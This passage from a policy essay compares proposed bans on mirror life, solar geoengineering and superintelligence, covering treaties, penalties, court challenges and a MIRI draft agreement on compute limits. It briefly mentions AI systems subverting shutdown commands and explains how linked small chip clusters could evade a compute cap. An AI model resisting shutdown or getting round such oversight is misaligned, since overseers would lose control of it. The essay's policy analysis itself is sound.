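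Many suppliers already screen voluntarily, but screening costs them money, and a customer who dislikes the questions can go to a competitor who doesn't ask any. A legal duty to screen would remove that competitor's advantage, at least within one country.

Screening is a rule on inputs, like the IAEA's accounting for plutonium, and it forbids very little by itself. A vaccine developer may need the same sequence as a terrorist, so the seller has to judge the buyer as well as the order. The list of sequences will also go out of date for the same reasons as a list of pathogens. The supply chain is much harder to control than the one for AI chips, because firms in many countries sell DNA and a laboratory with its own synthesis machine may not need to order any. Screening would probably stop careless or amateur buyers more often than it would stop a government programme.

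### The warning about mirror life

Scientists first raised the dangers of mirror life in 1992, but funders continued to treat it as an interesting challenge. As late as 2019, the U.S. National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to design and build mirror cells (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). Attitudes changed in December 2024, when 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards mirror life, published a warning in *Science* with a long technical report. The signatories included two Nobel laureates and the geneticist Craig Venter, who is not usually associated with avoiding risk, according to Salon (2025).

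They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria or other mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safeguards against escape, "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". They also wanted governments to forbid research aimed at making mirror bacteria and funders not to support it, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Reconsidering "Mirror Life"* (2025). Since new evidence could lift the restriction, they were asking for a moratorium with no end date.

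One of their reasons was that medicine would have little to offer. Most antibiotics are "handed", so they fit their natural targets but probably not the mirror versions. Doctors would have no vaccine ready. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that researchers might develop treatments for people, but that it is probably impossible to protect every affected species and the wider environment.

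At a 2025 conference marking fifty years since the Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, participants signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Scientists and ethicists who met in Paris that June reached a similar conclusion, according to the Institut Pasteur. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but this advisory body cannot impose one. The scientific advisory board of the UN Secretary-General wants international safeguards well before anyone can make a mirror organism, according to United Nations University. The National University of Singapore planned another international meeting for autumn 2026.

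Two American universities organised a meeting in 2025 where more than 125 people discussed how safety rules might develop alongside the science, but not whether the work should ever happen, according to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025).

Legislators have done much less. As of September 2026, no government had banned mirror-life research by statute, according to Huxiu. The American funding policy is the strongest official rule so far, and it mentions mirror organisms only in footnotes. Several American funders have also refused to pay for attempts to create them. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, added mirror biology to its guidance on research with "potential misuse risk". A privately financed laboratory could therefore try to build a mirror bacterium without breaking any law written to stop it, although general laboratory safety rules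 might still apply.

### Mirror drugs and mirror organisms

Any statute would have to allow mirror molecules, which chemists already make and test as medicines. The body's enzymes cannot easily break down a mirror peptide (a short chain of mirror amino acids), so the drug lasts longer and patients need fewer doses. It is also less likely to cause an allergic reaction, as Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) explains. Because a mirror peptide cannot reproduce, a toxic one would harm only the people who took it, and the manufacturer could withdraw it. A mirror bacterium, however, could multiply and spread to people who never agreed to any experiment.

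The WHO does not treat mirror molecules as a focus of concern. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, a mirror organism would have no practical benefit. Such an organism could be used to make mirror drugs, but the WHO thinks improved chemical methods could supply enough of them.

The distinction is clear in principle but easy to get wrong in a statute. A ban on organisms containing any mirror molecules would outlaw ordinary bacteria, whose cell walls include some right-handed amino acids. A ban on organisms made "entirely" of mirror molecules, which is how the WHO describes mirror life, would arguably miss one that contained a single ordinary part. Drafters could instead base the ban on whether an organism's proteins and genetic material are mostly mirror-image and whether it can reproduce. They should also cover organisms that depend on special nutrients in the laboratory, since the *Science*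 paper does not treat such safeguards as reliable.

A ban could also begin earlier, at one of the steps towards a complete organism:

| Stage | Status in 2026 | Main use | Who would forbid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror drug molecules | Chemists make them | Longer-lasting medicines | Hardly anyone |
| Mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material | Laboratories have built some | Research and cheaper production | Few people |
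| Mirror ribosome | Not yet made | Easier production of mirror proteins | Some scientists |
| Mirror organism | Hypothetical | Possibly drug production | The *Science* authors and many others |

Most of the disagreement is about the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes build proteins in every cell, and a mirror version would be a large step towards a working mirror cell. It would make a legally clear red line because it is a specific object, and it would exist before any mirror organism could multiply. At a workshop in September 2025, the biochemist Andrew Ellington suggested that it might be the place to stop. Another participant, Joel Schneider, thought that significant technical hurdles might still separate a mirror ribosome from a mirror organism. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports both views, but it records individual opinions rather than a consensus.

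Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Ireland that he would prefer nobody to make mirror ribosomes. He could accept them for producing drugs without cells, provided nobody ever put one into an organism or a synthetic cell. That compromise keeps the benefits, but it restricts how the ribosomes are used instead of banning them, so it has the weakness of any rule based on purpose. Drawing the line earlier, at the ribosome itself, would be safer, much as a limit on AI has to sit below the level that legislators fear. If the WHO is right about chemical methods, this would make some mirror drugs more expensive or slower to produce but would not eliminate them.

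The American policy's footnotes name only "creation of mirror organisms", so reviewers would have to decide whether a ribosome project had a non-trivial chance of leading to one. Screening DNA orders against a list of dangerous sequences would not flag a mirror copy of a harmless microbe, because the copy would have the same genetic sequence as the original. Suppliers would have to check whether the customer wanted the natural or mirror form of the molecule.

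### Whether it is too early

In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Glickstein (2026) writes that mirror life is probably 10 to 30 years away, and no group is known to be working on a complete organism. A month after the warning, the Congressional Research Service (2025) reported that some researchers doubt it is prudent to call for a moratorium so long before anyone has shown that mirror life is feasible or documented a threat from it.

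The evidence of danger is also uneven. Computer simulations by Fady's centre suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria. It is less certain that immune systems would fail to detect them, partly because the sugars that help the body recognise intruders vary in handedness between species. Participants at the National Academies workshop disagreed about whether a mirror organism could find enough food in the wild and whether predators would eat it. Fady wants laboratories to test the immune response directly, which they could do with mirror molecules alone. Those molecules would stay legal under every serious proposal.

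Supporters of an early ban reply that proof might come only once the organism exists. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) warns that there are few reliable early signs and that containment could become impossible with the first successful experiment. It recommends starting on legislation and treaties now because they take so long. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than fifteen years from the start of serious negotiations to its entry into force, so even a decade's notice could be too short. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe notes that many people who call action premature have not said what signs would show that it was time to act.

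If mirror bacteria turn out to be impossible to make, or too weak to survive outdoors, we will have lost almost nothing by banning their creation. Banning mirror ribosomes, however, would deprive drug researchers of a useful tool either way. There is thus a good case for banning the bacteria now and revisiting the harder decision about ribosomes as results from the immune experiments come in. Fady calls a ban on the bacteria "a simple ask" and is disappointed that the main scientific bodies have not agreed to it.

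### Whether a ban would advertise the danger

A government that publicly bans an organism because it could devastate the biosphere might also give someone the idea of making it. Kalra and colleagues accept that a state or group could pursue mirror life because it rejected the warnings, thought it could control the risks, or imagined that the organism would make a manageable weapon.

Secrecy would be hard to achieve, however, because the idea has been in print since 1992 and the materials and skills exist in many countries. Kalra and colleagues think that attempts to hide the subject would also destabilise relations between governments, because each would wonder what the others were concealing. If the risk were kept quiet, well-meaning scientists might also carry on without knowing about it. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, was written by a researcher who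 works both at the bench and on safety, but who missed the early warning signs and began speaking against mirror life only after other people presented the evidence.

The objection is stronger against publishing technical details than against a law that forbids the organism. It also applies to careless official statements. A minister who described mirror life as a weapon a rival might be building could start the race the ban was meant to prevent. Kalra and colleagues therefore want the United States to involve China from the beginning, and to promise never to develop mirror life even if it suspects another country is trying.

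## Defining the line for geoengineering

Anyone drafting a ban on solar geoengineering has to set a threshold, because a few grams of sulphur dioxide released high in the atmosphere have no measurable effect on the climate, whereas a mirror bacterium could multiply from a single cell. Geoengineering is also hard to define. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) quotes the World Climate Research Programme's definition of it as "deliberate large-scale manipulations of the planetary environment" meant to counteract human-caused climate change. A ban based on that definition would also cover carbon removal, which many governments include in their net-zero plans.

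### Stratospheric aerosol injection

The leading method of solar geoengineering copies large volcanic eruptions. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere, about 20 km up. Over several weeks the gas would turn into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid, which winds would spread around the world. In a large programme, the droplets would reflect roughly 1% of incoming sunlight. Rain washes such droplets out of the lower atmosphere within days. In the stratosphere they last a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them for as long as anyone wanted the cooling.

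Climate models and past eruptions both suggest that global temperatures could start to fall within months, according to Lazard. The cooling would be uneven and would also change rainfall, though models differ on whether some regions would get more or less rain. The droplets would not reduce the carbon dioxide that is making the oceans more acidic.

### Termination shock

Termination shock is the rapid return of hidden warming after a large programme stops suddenly. If the droplets had been masking 1°C of warming, most of it would return within about a decade. The Earth currently warms by about a quarter of a degree per decade, so temperatures would rise four or five times as fast, and farmers and wildlife would have far less time to adapt. If the programme had been masking only 0.1°C, hardly anyone would notice the change.

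An operator could avoid the shock by winding the programme down over several decades. If one country stopped without warning, others could take over within months, provided they had suitable aircraft. The worst case is a war or economic collapse severe enough to ground everyone's aircraft for years.

An inspector can halt a training run or destroy a bacterial sample at once, but because of termination shock, an order to ground a mature spraying fleet would cause the harm that a ban on solar geoengineering is meant to prevent. Such a ban works best before large-scale use begins, and it needs a phase-out schedule in case someone starts anyway.

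### What the treaties forbid

The oldest relevant treaty is the Environmental Modification Convention of 1977, which governments negotiated after the United States seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to flood enemy supply routes. It binds 78 countries, including the United States, Russia and China. They may not use environmental modification as a weapon against another member if the effects would be "widespread, long-lasting or severe". However, the convention expressly exempts peaceful uses. A government that sprayed particles to protect its people from heat would probably not breach it, even if the spraying accidentally caused a drought in a neighbouring country.

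In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a decision asking governments to prevent climate-related geoengineering until "science-based, global, transparent and effective" controls exist. The decision is not binding, because it only "invited" members to do this, though it has the form of a moratorium and campaigners often call it one. It also exempts small research studies in controlled settings, and the United States has never joined the convention.

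The *2013 Amendment to the 1996 Protocol* (2013) is much closer to a red line. It would change the London Protocol, which controls dumping at sea, to bar members from allowing the kinds of marine geoengineering listed in an annex. So far the annex lists only ocean fertilisation, which means adding nutrients such as iron to seawater so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. A government could permit this only as legitimate scientific research.

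The amendment restricts only the activities listed in the annex, so a company could use an unlisted method without breaching it. In *Marine geoengineering*, however, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency that administers the protocol, calls the annex a "positive list" of permitted methods.

The amendment is not in force. *Amendment to Article 6 of the Protocol*, which records an earlier change to the same treaty, says two-thirds of the members must accept an amendment before it takes effect. The protocol has just over 50 members, so about three dozen must accept this one. By 2025, twelve years after its adoption, the IMO listed nine acceptances. The IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering* reports that the members made a plan that year to increase ratifications. In the meantime they rely on non-binding resolutions and statements, including one from 2023 which,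 by the IMO's summary, says that marine geoengineering other than legitimate research "should be deferred".

Members are considering adding four more techniques to the annex. Two of them reflect sunlight, one by spraying sea salt into low clouds and the other by putting bubbles or reflective particles on the water. Even if members add both, the protocol will remain a poor fit for stratospheric injection, because it regulates what people put into the sea.

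### Bans in American states

No treaty bans geoengineering, but three American states do. Tennessee banned it in 2024, and Louisiana and Florida followed in 2025. Tennessee's law sets no penalty of its own, so the general penalties in the state's air-pollution law appear to apply.

The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to geoengineering and weather modification activities* (2025) forbids releasing a substance or device into the air over the state for the "express purpose" of affecting the temperature, weather, climate or sunlight. Offenders face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000, or $5,000 for an aircraft's operator. A company, its directors and its employees can all be guilty, and each violation is a separate offence. Airports must report every month on any aircraft equipped for such releases, and can lose state funding if they don't.

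The law sets no minimum quantity, and it treats cloud seeding, which aims to produce local rain, the same as an attempt to cool the planet. Read literally, it might cover a citrus grower who burns smoky heaters to protect trees from frost. Yet it would do little to stop solar geoengineering, because an aircraft could release particles over the Atlantic and winds would carry them across Florida.

FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida cracks down on ‘cloud seeding’ under new weather modification ban* reports that legislators passed the law amid online claims of secret weather manipulation, but that it is unclear whether anyone has carried out such operations in the state. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* attributes the wider wave of bills to the "chemtrail" theory, which holds that aircraft trails contain secret chemicals. Legislators in 29 states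 introduced 70 bills in the session before August 2026, and only one became law.

A local government in Alaska chose permits instead. In the summer of 2026, a company called Rainmaker tested cloud seeding near the town of Homer without many residents knowing. On 20 October the Kenai Peninsula Borough, which has just under 60,000 people, passed a law requiring anyone who wants to modify the weather or climate to disclose the plan and get permission, or pay a fine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026) exaggerates when it says that no government had done this before, since Florida required licences for weather modification until its ban replaced them.

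### Experiments and companies

Very few researchers have released anything outdoors. Harvard scientists planned to send up a balloon that would release up to about 2 kg of mineral dust and then measure how it behaved. In 2021, after objections from the Saami people and environmental groups, they suspended a preliminary flight in Sweden that would have released nothing. They cancelled the project in 2024. The same year, officials in Alameda, California, stopped a University of Washington experiment that sprayed sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier. The particles were harmless, but the city had not known about the experiment in advance.

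In 2025, by contrast, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including several small outdoor experiments. One was designed to carry mineral samples into the stratosphere on a balloon and bring them back without releasing any. Australian researchers have also been testing cloud brightening as a way to protect the Great Barrier Reef.

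Make Sunsets, an American start-up, launched balloons containing a few grams of sulphur dioxide from Mexico in 2022 without asking the Mexican government, and sold "cooling credits". In January 2023 Mexico announced that it would not allow solar geoengineering experiments. The company moved its launches to the United States, where federal law requires people who modify the weather to report it but doesn't require a licence. The Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about the balloons in 2025.

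Stardust Solutions, a more serious company founded by Israeli scientists, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own reflective particle and the equipment to spread it, and said it would deploy the particle only if governments asked it to. It planned to test the particle inside a high-altitude aircraft that drew in air from the stratosphere. Florida's law probably wouldn't cover such a test, because nothing would leave the aircraft, yet the results could do more to advance full-scale use than hundreds of Make Sunsets balloons.

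More than 250 people attended a summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik in October 2026, and Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) found them deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. Planetary Security Initiative's *From a climate tool to an instrument of power* (2026) summarises a French report warning that private companies are gaining influence over the field.

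### From a balloon to a volcano

The quantities involved vary enormously:

| Event | Material | Where it goes | Meant to cool the planet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make Sunsets balloon, 2022 | Less than 10 g of sulphur dioxide | Stratosphere, if the balloon gets that far | Yes |
| Harvard's cancelled flight | Up to about 2 kg of mineral dust | About 20 km | No, to study the particles |
| Programme to cool the Earth by 1°C | Roughly 10 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year | About 20 km | Yes |
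| Eruption of Mount Pinatubo, 1991 | 15 to 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide | Above 20 km | No |
| World shipping before 2020 | About 10 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year | Near the sea surface | No |

The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the Earth by about 0.5°C for about a year. Sulphur in ships' fuel was an accidental form of geoengineering, because it also cooled the Earth by making clouds brighter. In 2020 the IMO, which also administers the rules on marine geoengineering, cut the permitted sulphur content from 3.5% to 0.5% to protect people's lungs. Most estimates suggest that this has warmed the planet by a few hundredths of a degree.

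An **intent** test excludes volcanoes and ships, and most existing rules use one. But it doesn't distinguish Make Sunsets from a programme a trillion times larger. Oddly, it would also make the smoke from dirty ship fuel ordinary pollution if the IMO allowed the fuel again because it was cheaper, but geoengineering if the IMO did so to cool the planet. A prosecutor could easily prove the purpose of a company that sells cooling credits, but a government could describe its first flights as atmospheric research.

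**Mass** distinguishes the balloon from the full programme, but not the full programme from shipping. Operators could also evade a per-flight limit by making more flights. Reynolds and Wagner, in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, consider whether environmental groups and other private actors could cool the planet with large numbers of small balloons. At 1 kg of sulphur dioxide per balloon, reaching the quantity in the table would take about 10 billion balloons a year, so this danger seems remote. A limit on each operator's annual total would still be safer.

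A rule that bans releases only in the stratosphere would exclude ship exhaust, which rain soon removes. But the stratosphere begins at about 17 km over the tropics and as low as 8 km near the poles, where ordinary airliners already fly through it and leave some sulphur behind. The rule would also miss cloud brightening, which takes place close to the surface.

A combination works better than any one of them. A treaty could require notice of every deliberate release of reflective particles into the stratosphere, and ban any operator from releasing more than, say, 100 tonnes a year. At the rate in the table, 100 tonnes would cool the Earth by about 0.00001°C, which is too little to measure. Countries would also need to agree a limit on their combined releases, so that an operator couldn't split a large programme among many companies. The limits would have to reflect how much sunlight each material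 blocks, since companies such as Stardust are working on alternatives to sulphur. But they would go out of date far more slowly than a limit on training compute, because there is no sign of particles becoming three times as effective every year.

### The Non-Use Agreement

Many supporters of a ban would reject any such allowance, because they object to the development of the technology as well as to the particles. On 17 January 2022 more than 60 senior climate scientists and governance scholars called for an International Non-Use Agreement, and the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign now has the support of more than 600 academics. Biermann, Oomen and colleagues, in *Solar geoengineering*, set out the academic case. The open letter, Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *We Call for an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering*, wants governments to make five commitments:

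1. **No public funding.** National funding agencies could not support the development of the technology. The letter doesn't mention private investors, who are now paying for Stardust.
2. **No outdoor experiments.** Each government would ban them in areas under its jurisdiction. There is no minimum size, so Harvard's 2 kg of dust would be illegal. Experiments on the high seas could escape unless governments also controlled their own ships and aircraft.
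3. **No patents.** This would cover supporting technology too, such as changes to aircraft. It would make the field less attractive to investors, although a company could keep its methods secret instead.
4. **No deployment.** Governments would agree not to deploy technology "if developed by third parties". A treaty would need broader wording, or a government might argue that it was free to use something its own armed forces had developed.
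5. **No support in international institutions.** Governments would object to treating solar geoengineering as a policy option, including in assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body.

The agreement would still permit general climate research, and its drafters might exempt local measures such as making surfaces more reflective. The proposed ban has no end date or condition for lifting it, so it is a true prohibition. The letter doesn't explain how anyone would detect or punish a violation.

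African governments have given the idea the most support. Their environment ministers called for a non-use mechanism in 2023 and repeated the call in 2025, when they also urged African states to work towards a resolution at the UN General Assembly, according to Hassan (2025), in *What Would a Fair and Inclusive SRM Non-Use Process Look Like?*

Talks at the UN Environment Assembly in February 2024 showed how far apart governments are. Switzerland proposed a group of experts to gather information about solar geoengineering. African countries and others wanted the text to favour non-use, but governments more open to research would not accept that, and Switzerland withdrew the proposal. A Swiss attempt in 2019 had also failed, and the assembly has not adopted a resolution on the subject. Governments that can't agree to collect information are unlikely to agree on a ban soon.

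In May 2026 a UN Environment Programme working paper found that solar geoengineering was not "a viable climate response". The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Precaution Means Non-Use* welcomed that finding but argued that the paper's conclusions did not consistently follow from its evidence. The working paper had described further research, under global oversight, as a prudent way forward.

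### The emergency argument

The main objection to a ban is that people may one day badly need the technology. The UN Environment Programme expects warming to pass 1.5°C in the coming years and perhaps to peak between 2.2°C and 3.6°C this century, according to Ifri's *Solar Radiation Management*. Cutting emissions would take decades to bring temperatures down. If ice sheets began to collapse or heatwaves killed millions, stratospheric injection might be the only way to cool the planet within a few years. The Federation of American Scientists argues that bans would remove this "hazard response tool" before anyone has studied it properly.

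A treaty could include an exception for emergencies, but nobody could use it without preparation. No existing aircraft can carry heavy loads to 20 km in the necessary numbers, and engineers would need years to design and build a fleet. Parson, Buck and colleagues (2024) argue that if governments refuse to fund research now, future leaders will have less information to make a safe and fair decision. A desperate government might then go ahead anyway, knowing less about the consequences.

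Supporters of non-use reply that research makes deployment more likely because it creates companies, careers and government programmes that benefit from continuing. They add that it gives polluters a reason to delay cutting emissions. They also doubt that research can provide the missing knowledge, because only full-scale deployment would show how the climate responds. By then people would already be living with the results, as the ecologist Wolfgang Cramer says in the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026). The legal scholar Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and her co-authors, including Cramer, conclude that precaution in international law requires governments not to develop geoengineering.

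Cramer is right about regional rainfall, but small tests could show how a new particle affects ozone. Kushnir (2026) argues in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* that engineered particles could help build the measuring tools that any decision would require, presumably including a decision never to use the technology.

There is little direct evidence that research leads to deployment. Scientists have modelled stratospheric injection for decades, but nobody has attempted it on a large scale. Stardust is a better example for the critics, because its investors will probably make money only if a government buys its product. This is a good argument for restricting commercial development, but a weaker one for ending openly published public research. If governments stopped funding that research while private funding continued, companies would end up with most of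 the expertise.

### How cheap it would be to act alone

Published estimates of the cost of stratospheric injection are very low by the standards of climate policy. In 2018 Wake Smith, a former aviation executive, and the economist Gernot Wagner estimated an average of about $2.25 billion a year over the first 15 years of a programme that started small and grew steadily. Smith later estimated the cost at around $18 billion a year for each degree of cooling. About twenty countries spend more than that on their armed forces. These estimates cover aircraft, material and flights, but not compensation for crop failures.

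The country that wants the most cooling from solar geoengineering can afford to provide it, and everyone else has to live with the result. Emissions cuts have the opposite problem, because every country is tempted to let others pay for them. The campaign's open letter warns that a few powerful countries might go ahead with geoengineering even if most opposed them. Kelkar (2026), in *Weather sovereignty*, reports that the US and Chinese governments have begun to treat control of the atmosphere as a national security issue.

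Besides the cost, a rogue program would face pressure from other governments. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports one researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. In Smith and Wagner's plan, almost 100 specially built aircraft would make about 60,000 flights a year by the fifteenth year. Other governments would see the aircraft even without satellite and balloon measurements of the stratosphere, and would have years to respond with sanctions or force. A small country would probably give in, but the United States or China might not, so a non-use agreement without them would leave out the governments most able to ignore others' objections.

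## Who would enforce a ban, and with what penalties

Nobody can easily force the United States or China to obey a ban on stratospheric spraying, AI or mirror life. A government can more easily enforce a ban within its own country, because it can close a company and imprison the people who run it. Most proposals therefore leave companies and laboratories to national law and use a treaty for governments.

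### A Department of Artificial Intelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create a cabinet-level department to enforce it. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, the department would monitor leading AI systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Destroying one might be the hardest job, because officials would have to find every copy of the model's files, and anyone who has the files can copy them.

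The pause on advanced AI would start immediately and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, Stan reports. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit a plan before starting development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call. For systems below the red line, the bill would work as a licensing scheme. Casar told reporters that letting companies set their own limits "is not how this works in any other industry".

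The staffing condition would give the president a lot of power. A president could prolong the pause by leaving senior posts empty, or avoid it by quickly appointing officials who approved everything.

A president can also decline to enforce a law. In 2024 Congress banned the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Within days, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he extended the delay several times while officials negotiated a sale. A ban on superintelligence would be equally weak under a president who wanted the country to build it.

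The department could expect some help from inside the industry, because employees who believe AI threatens humanity have a strong reason to report a secret project. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

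### Prison and the corporate death penalty

The bill would punish individuals with up to 20 years in prison and companies with the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolving a company or revoking its charter. The prison term is shorter than the 25-year minimum that has applied since 2004 to developing an atomic weapon without authority, although Sanders and Casar call it similar to existing penalties for that crime. The 20-year maximum matches the one for helping a foreign terrorist power's weapons programme.

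| Offence in American law | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Developing an atomic weapon | 25 years to life in prison |
| Developing a biological weapon | Up to life in prison |
| Developing superintelligence (proposed) | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution for companies |
| Geoengineering over Florida | Up to five years in prison and a $100,000 fine |
| Making a mirror bacterium for peaceful purposes | No specific offence |

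The penalties aren't proportional to the danger. A person could go to prison for releasing a few grams of sulphur dioxide over Florida, but not for building an organism that might spread throughout the biosphere.

Criminologists generally find that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Prison may also fail to deter executives, because one who expects superintelligence to bring limitless wealth, or power over the government, will not worry much about a trial several years later. Engineers would share the risk of prison without most of the reward, so the law would probably deter them more, and a company cannot train a frontier model without them.

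A fine would be a weaker threat to a company than dissolution, because the company could treat it as a business cost. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would fine developers that refuse federal testing at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). At the minimum rate, that comes to $365 million a year, which a leading AI company could afford.

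However, courts cannot easily undo a dissolution. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff shredded documents about the energy company Enron. The firm, which had about 28,000 American employees, collapsed within months. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

Dissolving an AI company would not by itself remove the danger, either. A liquidator normally sells a company's assets to pay its creditors, and these would include the chips and perhaps the forbidden model. The law would have to keep both away from other developers.

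### Whether a ban on research could survive in court

Someone would almost certainly challenge a ban on AI research under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that this protection covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges accepted that code also makes machines do things, which gives the government more room to regulate it. A law aimed at conduct can restrict some speech if it serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and goes no further than necessary. The Supreme Court applied a similar standard to the TikTok law and deferred to Congress on national security.

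A ban on large training runs would probably pass this test. Running thousands of chips for months is an industrial activity, and the danger comes from the resulting system rather than from anything the developer wants to express. The Supreme Court has never recognised a constitutional right to experiment, and state bans on human cloning have stood for more than two decades. Germany's constitution explicitly protects freedom of research, yet German law punishes cloning a human embryo with up to five years in prison.

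A ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend, because American courts presume that an order stopping publication in advance is unconstitutional. A federal judge issued one in 1979, barring the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The judge wrote that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which is close to the reasoning behind a red line. But the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

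Hydrogen-bomb design is also a narrow subject that Congress had specifically made secret, whereas a ban on any research that advances AI towards superintelligence could cover a large part of computer science. It would be legally safer to ban only the experiments, not papers or lectures, but new ideas would then continue to make small training runs more powerful.

The Constitution also requires due process before the government takes someone's liberty or property. The main difficulty with prison sentences is that the bill's definitions are vague. Before officials dissolved a company or destroyed a model, they would normally have to give the owner notice and a hearing. Courts allow exceptions in emergencies. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago destroy rotten poultry before giving the owner a hearing. A judge might accept the same treatment for a dangerous model, but the model could be worth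 billions of dollars and officials could be wrong about the danger. Switching it off and sealing its files would usually protect the public until a court decided, unless someone stole a copy first.

### A treaty run by the United States and China

If only the United States stopped advancing AI, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably reach the same point within a couple of years. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that has long warned about superintelligence, therefore drafted an agreement meant to cover every country.

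An Executive Council would govern the AGI ban, with the United States and China as its only initial members. They could later admit other countries with power over AI development, but would keep the council small so that it could change the rules quickly. A technical body would coordinate restrictions and inspections. Since neither government would trust the other, each would also use its own intelligence services to check for cheating.

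| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10^22 operations | Allowed without approval |
| Keeping chips equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100s in one place | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or weakens inspection | Banned |
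| Special-purpose AI, such as software for self-driving cars | Allowed |

The ban on training starts at a tenth of the level in the Sanders and Casar bill. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so its developer could not legally train another like it. People could still use existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

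Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so many university laboratories and small companies would fall below the cap. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second but runs at 40% of that speed, 16 chips perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. They would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations in about 18 days but would need almost five years to reach 10^24. An owner who secretly linked 100 such clusters could, in theory, reach 10^24 in 18 days. The cap therefore works only if inspectors can detect small clusters that have been linked.

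The research ban is the most controversial part, and Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea". They include it because better training methods need less computing, so a limit on computing alone would eventually require governments to monitor home computers, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips from the start.

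They think enforcement is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. For medium-sized training runs, inspectors would also check that developers used only approved methods, since a new algorithm would be a sign that someone had done forbidden research.

Members of the agreement would first deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside it. They would use diplomacy, visa bans and economic sanctions against a country that still tried to build superintelligence. If those failed, they could turn to other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project, a phrase broad enough to include cyberattacks and bombing.

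The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it only after researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to develop more advanced AI.

They admit that the agreement would have serious costs:

- People would lose the benefits of more capable AI.
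- Governments could abuse the power to monitor computing and track researchers.
- The United States would give up its lead in AI.
- Inspections could leak sensitive information.
- Industry and financial markets would lose money.

One argument for accepting the risk of government abuse is that the present course is more dangerous, because between one and ten people might end up controlling the first obedient superintelligence. This is persuasive if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away or impossible, a ban would give governments new powers while giving the public little protection.

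One weakness the draft doesn't list is that its two-member council probably could not punish either member, since neither would vote for sanctions on itself. Other countries would also have to obey rules they had no vote on. The agreement leaves most AI chips in use, so a country that withdrew could quickly start a forbidden training run, a danger that Scher and colleagues acknowledge. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would also lose much of today's AI.

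### What the Security Council can do

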